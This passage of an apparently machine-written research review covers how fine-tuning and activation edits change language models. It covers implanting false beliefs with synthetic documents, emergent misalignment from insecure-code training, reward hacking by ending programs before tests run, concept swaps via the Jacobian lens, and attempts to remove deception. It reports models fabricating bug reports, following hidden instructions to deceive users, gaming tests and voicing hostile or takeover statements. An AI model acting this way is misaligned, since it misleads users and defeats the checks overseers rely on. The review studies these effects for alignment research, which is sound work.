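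Two further experiments show that variety matters separately from the amount of training. With the number of training steps fixed, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 reduced endorsement of an egregious falsehood about programming from 80% to 50%. The other experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. Paraphrases of the original description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tasks that depend on the fact indirectly.

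These results support the idea that a fact must appear in many contexts before a model uses it in many contexts. They don't settle why models abandon egregiously false facts under criticism. A better test would train one model on documents that restate the inverse cube law and another on the same amount of text working out what the law implies for tides and satellites. If the second model kept stating the law under criticism much more reliably at every amount of training text, then the related facts themselves would matter, not just the amount of text.

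The change to the weights can be much narrower than the text that produces it. Slocum and colleagues cut the rank of this change from 64 to one. The rank-one change implanted the facts much less well after one pass through the documents, but strongly after ten.

### Consequences that did not follow

*What happens when you train models on false facts*, another LessWrong post, used truth probes to check whether implanting a false fact also makes its consequences more credible. For each of three false facts, the author wrote 20 statements that the fact would make more likely. If astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, for example, schools would probably have updated their science curricula. The table gives the change in the probe's average score after SDF, on a scale from 0 to 1.

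| False fact | Llama 3 model | The fact itself | Its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic varies from place to place | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Arithmetic varies from place to place | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 |

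In the larger model, the consequences became more credible only for the arithmetic fact. The planet fact was a poor test because both models scored it above 0.8 before training. The cake result is more informative because the fact's score rose by 0.38 but its consequences' scores did not rise. However, some of the consequences follow only loosely, so a small shift isn't always a mistake.

Training also weakened the general separation between truth and falsehood. In the 8B model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes the drop to the false content, which fits with the gap staying the same after training on two sets of ordinary dialogues. But the gap also fell, to 0.75, after training on mathematical reasoning, so training on an unusual kind of text may be enough to cause the drop.

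Other researchers have reproduced the main finding about SDF. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents in which honey spoils quickly, and got scores close to the earlier ones for egregious facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made 25 SDF models, each with its own false fact. They read the middle layers with the Jacobian lens, a tool from Gurnee and colleagues that translates an activation vector into words it makes more likely. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when an SDF model processed a falsehood, except when the falsehood was the one implanted by training. The SDF models had also become worse at telling real things from invented ones.

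To avoid a new training run for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on these false facts without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged directly, it abandoned them more often than the SDF models did. Still, training changed how the model treats almost any claim in that part of the prompt, including claims it had never seen.

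### Emergent misalignment

SDF is meant to make one change spread, but fine-tuning can also spread a change that was meant to stay narrow. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then answered questions unrelated to code with hostile statements, including some about killing people and taking over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

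Their controls help show what the model had learned. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). The change therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant writing the code, not just on the code being insecure.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a wider set of tests, on which deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. They also trained 12 open models twice each, on secure and on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more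 misaligned in both runs. One of these was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal, the version trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun", while the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship".

These models learned most of the task before their other answers became measurably worse. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, and no decline was measurable yet. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping before the difference became statistically significant preserved 93% of the task on average, though smaller changes could already have been under way.

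*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, using other harmful datasets. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced it by removing a model's refusals in specific domains (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. The effect is real, but nobody can yet reliably predict its strength from a dataset's subject alone.

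*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found that a single rank-one LoRA update is enough to cause emergent misalignment. A ROME edit is also a rank-one change, but it often fails to change the answer to a closely related question. How far a change spreads evidently depends less on its size than on which existing parts of the network respond to it.

### Why narrow training spreads

If every training example is bad financial advice, a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the data as well as one that gives bad advice only about money, so training will produce whichever behavior it reaches more easily.

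The best-supported account so far is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* summarises work from 2026 in which models trained on different harmful datasets converged on a shared direction for general misalignment. The broad solution was more stable and gave a lower loss than a narrow one. This makes sense if pretraining has already given the network a direction for harmful conduct that components throughout the network use. Training then only has to increase activity along that direction. To give bad advice only about money, the network would also have to detect the subject and prevent that increase on other subjects.

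Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful example. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved on other questions. A model's loss can keep falling after it has more or less mastered the task, so this result need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's success in stopping early.

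Zhang and colleagues also predicted which questions would get misaligned answers after the harmful training. The activations that a question produced before this training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. Where the damage spreads therefore depends partly on how the network already represents the questions, much as the side effects of a direct edit depend on overlapping keys.

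Other researchers describe the change as the model adopting a bad character. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites work that found a learned direction for an "evil persona" that is strongly active in misaligned models. The two accounts are compatible, since such a persona could be the easy, general solution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question contested.

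### An implanted belief and later training

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) tried to use SDF to prevent emergent misalignment. They gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing them, which it could do only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but it scored about as well on other behaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

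Jose and Stastny then tried to put the same idea into the weights. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents in which cheating of this kind helps developers find faults and is compatible with good conduct. The implanted belief looked deep on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. The model described cheating favourably, applied this view to related tasks and defended it in debate. After the training that rewards cheating, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

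Jose and Stastny succeeded in another experiment, for which they wrote about 19,000 documents in which models that cheat also prefer to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not link the two. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. They conclude that SDF can create a new association that shapes later learning, but that at this scale it could not override an old one, the link between cheating and being bad in general.

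The two experiments also differ in other ways. The documents about acceptable cheating raised misalignment on one test even before the model learned to cheat, and Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. The failure is still informative about belief depth, because the usual tests measure how a belief affects what a model does now, but not how it affects what the model learns next.

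The documents came to about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact, so by the standards of the earlier tests, too little training can't explain the result. That is still very little compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Jose and Stastny leave open whether more text, unrestricted changes to the weights, or documents about the specific cheats would have worked.

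## Swapping two concepts inside a running model

Jose and Stastny's documents had to compete with an association that the model had learned long before. An activation intervention avoids this competition by swapping two representations directly while the model runs. If everything that uses a concept receives it through one point in the network, a single swap at that point is enough to exchange its role with another concept's. Gurnee and colleagues made such swaps in three Claude models, the most direct test so far of whether one swap is enough.

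### The Jacobian lens

Swapping two concepts requires a direction for each. The Jacobian lens supplies one for every token in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream vector *h* at layer ℓ and token position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. If the change is small, the shift is nearly proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects how that prompt happens to use *h*. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the effect that a direction has in general, so they averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

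*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over all *t*′ ≥ *t*

A language model ends by rescaling its final vector and multiplying it by a fixed matrix *U*, which gives a score for every token. The lens applies this last step to a vector from the middle of the network:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of *UJ*ℓ is the direction for one token.

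The lens can find concepts that the model isn't about to mention. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the lens's list at several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. In another test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the question. The model named lightning when it identified the thought, but did not use the word earlier in its reply.

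The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it gives the token the model is about to write. Between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the model, it shows more abstract concepts, which often persist from one token to the next. About 25 lens directions are typically active at once in this band, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. But later components are unusually sensitive to them. In the middle layers, an MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to a lens direction as to a random one, whereas it responds about as strongly to the output direction of a single neuron as to a random direction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of representations to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists propose as a small shared store that many separate brain processes can read.

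### How the swap works

Let the columns of a matrix *V* be the lens directions for two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant". The swap is

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*(new) = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. Applied to *h*, it gives the amounts of the two directions whose sum comes closest to *h*. "Swap" exchanges these two amounts, and the second line writes the result back. The part of *h* at right angles to both directions does not change.

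The pseudoinverse matters because the two directions may overlap. Suppose they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and *h* is (2.3, 0.4). Inner products give readings of 2.3 and 1.7, which count the overlap twice, whereas the pseudoinverse gives the actual amounts, 2 and 0.5. Swapping these amounts changes *h* to (1.7, 1.6) and the readings to 1.7 and 2.3. So components that measure either concept get exactly the value that the other concept had. For directions of length 1 at right angles, the formula reduces to the swap matrix from the argument about role exchange, with the same side effects on overlapping concepts.

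In most of the experiments, the researchers apply the swap at every token position across a band of layers and hold the two coordinates at their exchanged values. If a later layer in the band recomputes "spider" from the prompt and adds it back to the stream, the intervention overrides it again. Holding the values also prevents a second swap from undoing the first. The intervention does not change the model's weights.

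### Changing an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

Other swaps changed a planned rhyme and an answer in Chinese. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and at the start of the second line the lens showed "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed to fit. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long".

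Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the concept in that step for a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing the reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. If the intermediate swap worked only by bringing in the answer, both should have worked at the same depth.

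Any direction that encodes the animal might work equally well. To test this, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into a sum of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part carried only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Most of the remainder's effect came from later layers that converted it back into lens directions. When the researchers blocked this conversion, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

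### One swap for many questions

An edit that changes the answer to one question may affect only one of the parts of the network that use the concept. If the edit changes the concept's role, the answers to many questions should change accordingly, so Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap regardless of the question. When they swapped "France" for "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

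The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category. Each question had four possible subjects, which gave 12 ordered pairs to swap and 192 trials in total. Replacing France with China and replacing China with France were separate trials. The right new answer ranked first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

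Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. Success depended largely on how strongly the original concept's lens direction was active before the swap, and this activation was weakest for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the shared workspace, or it may represent them there in directions that don't match the number tokens. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

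Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the country swap would have changed at most one answer if each kind of question relied on its own copy of the country. But the researchers made the swap at every position and over many layers, so it would also have changed separate copies if they all used the same direction. The results are good evidence that many parts of the network share a code for "France", but they don't show that the network stores the country in one place. The shared code is the more useful finding for someone editing the network, because one rule can then change every copy.

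### What a swap leaves unchanged

Some uses of a concept did not follow the swap. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in languages that the text never named, and set several tasks that depended on the language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" with "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
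| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which contains a French sentence, switches language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens output about equally often in every task, but only some tasks depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues describe those tasks as report and flexible reasoning, and the others as automatic.

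However, the researchers applied this swap only to the question's tokens, so the passage kept its original representation of Spanish, and attention could carry that representation to later tokens. Claude may therefore have kept writing Spanish because the swap missed some copies of the concept, even if all the copies used the same direction.

A test on line lengths avoids this problem but has a different weakness. Claude read passages with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers replaced every length in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties inside the model, this time at every position. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of the length, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the text, it still broke lines where it had before the swap. However, the lens found almost no number words in the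 continuation task even without the swap, so there was little to replace.

Together, the two tests make it likely that continuing a text relies on other representations. In a broader experiment that supports this, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

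A concept can also have different effects at different depths. In one test, each of 63 prompts implied something without naming it. For example, a prompt might describe a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and Claude had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" early in the band barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say France when the task was to name another country. Removing the direction late in the band made Claude less likely to say France in both tasks. A swap limited to a few layers could therefore exchange one of a concept's effects and miss another.

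### Wide reorganisation after the swaps

The country swaps are evidence against the idea that each use of a concept must be edited separately. One operation, determined by two vectors at each layer, redirected the model's answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents, without anyone having to list them in advance. Weight edits that target a single fact often fail to change related answers like these.

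The language and line-length results support the premise that a concept affects behaviour by several routes. In the example where 60 of 100 readers followed a swap, the majority decided a single answer. Here the readers control different behaviours, so the effects of both groups are visible. Claude calls the passage French but continues it in Spanish. Zuboff's patient, who reports being blind but walks around by sight, shows a similar split. If "Spanish" had taken over the whole role of "French", the model would have continued in French. A full exchange would also require changing whatever controls the language of the text, but these experiments don't show whether that would take one more swap or hundreds.

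The swap follows one short rule, but applying it over 30 layers on a 100-token prompt changes 3,000 vectors. The researchers also knew which concept mattered for each prompt and turned on the swap only for that prompt. A permanent swap would have to work in every text, including a sentence that compares France with China, and it would have to avoid undoing itself when attention copies a swapped concept from one token to another. The experiments show that a compact change can redirect much of a concept's role during a run, but not that an equally compact change to the weights would do the same.

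### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, but many concepts are written with several tokens. It shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", and swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Gurnee and colleagues built new directions from passages that Claude had written to lead up to a given word. They averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear, then adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguished that word from others. Swapping these directions changed Claude's answer from Russian to German, and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven.

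In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) get such directions with less work. They use a fixed prompt to tell the model to remember a phrase, such as "black hole", and follow it with an unrelated sentence about Paris. They then take the activations during that sentence and subtract their usual values, which gives a direction for the whole phrase.

They tested the directions on 2,400 swaps in each of five open models. Each trial removed one concept from the activations and added another, at the strength the added concept had in a prompt that called for it. This differs slightly from exchanging two coordinates. The table gives the results for the models where this replacement worked best and worst. "New" is the percentage of trials in which the answer for the added concept was among the model's ten most probable answers, and "old" is the same percentage for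 the original answer.

| Change | Llama-3.3-70B, new | Llama-3.3-70B, old | Qwen3.6-27B, new | Qwen3.6-27B, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 60.2 | 3.8 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Add only | 58.0 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 48.7 |
| Remove only | 5.4 | 41.7 | 4.8 | 43.2 |
| Add a random direction | 1.7 | 92.7 | 4.8 | 96.8 |

The random directions had little effect, so the swaps don't work just by disturbing the model. Most of the effect comes from adding the new concept. Removing the old concept still left its answer in the top ten in over 40% of trials in these two models, which suggests that the models could often reach the answer without that direction. Ranking in the top ten is also easier than ranking first, which Gurnee and colleagues required.

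Other researchers have questioned how faithfully the Jacobian lens reads early layers, and have proposed a modified version, the R-lens. When Gong and colleagues tried both, the R-lens was much better at reading the hidden concept, putting it in the top ten for an average of 54.5% of prompts, compared with 36.6% for the Jacobian lens. But it hardly improved the swaps. The new answer reached the top ten in about 48% of trials on average with the R-lens and 46% with the Jacobian lens. So failures to read a concept explain few of the failed swaps. Gong and colleagues also point out that a model may not represent the intermediate concept that a question seems to require, in which case there would be nothing to swap.

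### Concepts that come from pictures

Single-token swaps do worse in a model that answers questions about images. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and swapped the directions for "Canada" and "Australia". The model then named the country as Australia but still gave Ottawa as its capital.

Huang and Wang suggest that a concept is spread over more directions when it comes from a picture, because no word in the input anchors it. They looked for the lens directions that best reconstructed what was distinctive about the model's activations for each flag. For Canada, the set included "Canadian" and "maple" as well as the country's name. They then replaced everything along these directions with the corresponding part from a run on the other flag:

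*h*(new) = (*I* − *Q*)*h*(Canada) + *Qh*(Australia)

*Q* keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and *I* − *Q* keeps the rest. With 25 directions for each country, the answer for the capital changed to Canberra. Across many pairs of flags, five directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every answer about capitals. Sets made only from forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half, even with about eight directions per country.

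If *Q* covered every direction, this method would replace the Canadian run with the Australian one and always give the new answer, so success with a large set of directions is less informative. Five directions per country are few in a space with thousands of dimensions, though the researchers replaced them at every layer of the language part of the model. They excluded directions for the names of capitals so that the edit wouldn't insert the answer directly.

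The model still did not answer every question correctly after a swap. When the researchers replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the capital became Tunis and the currency became the Tunisian dinar, but the internet domain and the telephone code were wrong. When they replaced Denmark with Jamaica and asked for the code of an airport serving the capital, the model gave Singapore's. Across 40 questions that required such an extra step, the model gave the right new answer more often when the researchers changed the capital's representation as well as the country's.

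A further test shows why redirecting an answer is weak evidence about how the model normally produces it. Huang and Wang ran the model on a plain grey image and copied in the country information from the run on the flag, using 35 directions. This restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases. Replacing the country information in the flag run with the grey image's values along the same directions spoiled only a small minority of the answers. Both effects occurred in 15% of cases.

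So these directions are usually enough to produce the right capital, but the model can usually produce it without them. When an editor writes in Australia, the new information may outweigh what remains about Canada elsewhere in the network. The grey image supplies no other country, so the remaining information can still produce "Ottawa". In all three model families that Huang and Wang tested, larger models depended less on these directions. If that is because larger models have more alternative routes to the answer, a complete swap, with nothing left in its old role, will be harder to make in them, even though overriding an answer may remain easy.

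### Moving an operation

The swaps from France to China change the input to an operation, such as finding a capital, but not the operation itself. Researchers have had less success in moving the operation. In 2026, researchers tested whether the state of an attention head could carry a requested computation from one prompt into another, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. About 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full set of controls. The head states they tested did not transfer the computation cleanly, and either had no effect or disturbed the output broadly.

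These results don't rule out an operation elsewhere in the network that can be transferred between prompts. The same method did transfer known operations into prompts that left the task open. Overriding a task that the prompt specifies is harder, and it is unclear whether the method would have detected a state that could do so. The results do show that a component can contribute to a computation in one prompt without being able to transfer it to another. Each exchange of roles therefore needs its own test across prompts, like the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on countries.

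### A lasting change through what the model would say

Gurnee and colleagues also used the workspace to make a lasting change, with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons through representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there, even when nobody asks about it.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" For the reply, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then removed the principles from the examples and trained the model only on the replies. The training did not reward the model for acting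 differently in the task itself.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The model had to write a progress report for each of 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means the report admits the fabrication and 1 means it presents the bug as real. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, the model's deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were also more prominent in the lens's readings before the model began to answer.

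To test whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for a list of such words. The table compares the original and trained models with and without those directions.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

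For the planted bugs, removing the directions cut the gap between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. For the hidden instructions, removing them cut the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25, because the original model got worse too. Most of the improvement on that test must have come through concepts missing from the list or changes the lens doesn't detect.

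The training made ideas about honesty active in more situations, where they affected what the model did, but it did not swap the causal roles of two concepts. It mainly changed what triggers the honesty concepts and relied on the effects they already had, which may be why training on the replies alone was enough. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know how widely the method works, or whether it can teach anything more specific than considering ethical principles in a certain kind of situation.

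## Deleting a concept and watching it return

Gurnee and colleagues made a model more honest by increasing the activity of concepts it already had. Another approach is to delete the concept behind the unwanted behaviour. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to delete deception from DistilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, and reports that deception came back every time.

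By deception Kapelko means deliberately giving a false answer when a prompt calls for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements for the experiment. Kapelko ran the model on both sets, trained sparse autoencoders on its MLP activity in layers 2 and 3, and gave each learned feature a deception score:

score = highest activation on false statements / (average activation on true statements + ε)

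Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features by zeroing the weights that write them. The number depended on how many the model could lose before its perplexity passed a fixed limit. Kapelko then trained the model on the false statements alone for five epochs, or passes through the data, and scored it again.

The score fell sharply after each removal, but during retraining it returned to its starting level and often rose higher. Ten cycles produced no lasting decline, while perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose 36%, from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko reads this as evidence that deception is distributed across the network and entangled with its general language ability.

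### Reasons to doubt the inference

The retraining taught the model what the removal was supposed to take away. Even if DistilGPT-2 had stored everything it knew about deception in 50 features and lost all of them, it could have built new ones from the 1,000 examples. Recovery is therefore about as likely if the concept was stored in a few features as if it was spread across many. Retraining on true statements or ordinary text would be a better test, because false answers would then be very unlikely to return unless something had survived the removal.

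The rise in perplexity is also weak evidence. Most of it came during retraining, and fifty epochs on a narrow set of false sentences would probably make any small model worse at predicting Wikipedia, even with nothing removed. The removals themselves did little damage, partly because Kapelko chose the number of features to keep the damage small. Repeating the retraining without removing anything would be a useful control, and so would removing random features. Kapelko acknowledges that the second control is missing.

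The score measures how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model gives false answers. Removing the top-scoring features will lower it regardless of what the model can still do. The score also compares a maximum with an average, which favours features that are rarely active. A feature that reaches strength 10 on one true statement and one false statement in every thousand, and is otherwise inactive, scores about 1,000, even though it doesn't distinguish the two sets. A feature with strength 10 on every false statement and 1 on every true one scores only 10.

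One of Kapelko's failed attempts may be more useful to people who edit models than the main result. At first, Kapelko kept blocking the same features, and perplexity reached 120 after the first round of retraining. The retraining had changed the model's representations so much that the old list of features no longer described them. Anyone who removes a feature and then trains the model further has to search for the concept again to check whether it is still gone.

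### Repair within a single run

A deleted function can also return without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

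For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers compensated. One would expect it to be at least as large, since breaking a layer may also disrupt others that rely on it. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. Both responses were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss. If such a layer normally adds 10 points to an answer's score, removing it lowers the score by only about 3.

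An attention layer that contributes more after a concept is deleted gives the model another route to the answer. But an MLP that lowers the answer's score less may just have less to lower, which can happen even if the model has no second copy of what was deleted.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar braking effect in undamaged models. In five of seven families of open models, many layers partly cancel the output of the layer before them. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so if the two outputs have equal length, the second layer undoes about a fifth of the first. Since the correction grows with the earlier layer's output, deleting that output should also remove the correction, making the net loss smaller than the output's size suggests. Some apparent self-repair may work this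 way, but this can't explain the self-repair documented in GPT-2, which doesn't show the pattern.

The reason for self-repair is unclear. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect.

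### Finding a dormant backup

The best-known backups in GPT-2's smallest version help it complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads normally copy that name to the output. Removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

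Backups like these are hard to find while the main components work. Suppose an answer's score is the larger of two heads' contributions, 3 from the main head and 2 from its backup. Removing only the backup leaves the score at 3, as does removing a head unrelated to the task. But once the main head is gone, removing the backup lowers the score from 2 to 0, while removing the unrelated head leaves it at 2.

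Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a search method. Given a set *S* of main components, they score every other component *u* by

growth(*u*) = *E*(removing *u* after *S*) − *E*(removing *u* from the intact model)

where *E* is the average size of the resulting change in the model's predictions, with every change squared. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

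They tested the method on the remaining 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method doesn't just detect heads that respond to any disturbance.

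They also removed the three main heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't compensate. Holding these eight lowered the lead of "Mary" by a further 0.90, while holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The results were weaker on other tasks. Growth scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

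In the Mary and John example, the main heads and their documented backups make up 11 of the model's 144 heads, so a function that survives a first deletion need not be spread over the whole network. The example also reveals another gap in Kapelko's experiment, because the deception score covers only layers 2 and 3 and would have missed any compensation in later layers. DistilGPT-2 may have been able to give false answers even when its score was lowest.

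### Relearning after pruning

Self-repair uses routes already in the weights, whereas relearning changes the weights. In an early study of relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. On DistilGPT-2 they also tried removing a random half. The table gives the F1 score for all kinds of name. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right, and its maximum is 1.

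| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT-2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT-2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained it within two epochs. In DistilGPT-2, removing random neurons did more than four times as much damage as removing the place-name neurons. If the task had depended mainly on the place-name neurons, removing them should have done more damage, although the scores for places alone could look different. Lo and colleagues interpret the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons, but DistilGPT-2 also had less to regain after losing its place-name neurons because the damage was smaller.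 DistilGPT-2 ended up better than it began, so the extra epochs taught it the task as well as repairing the damage.

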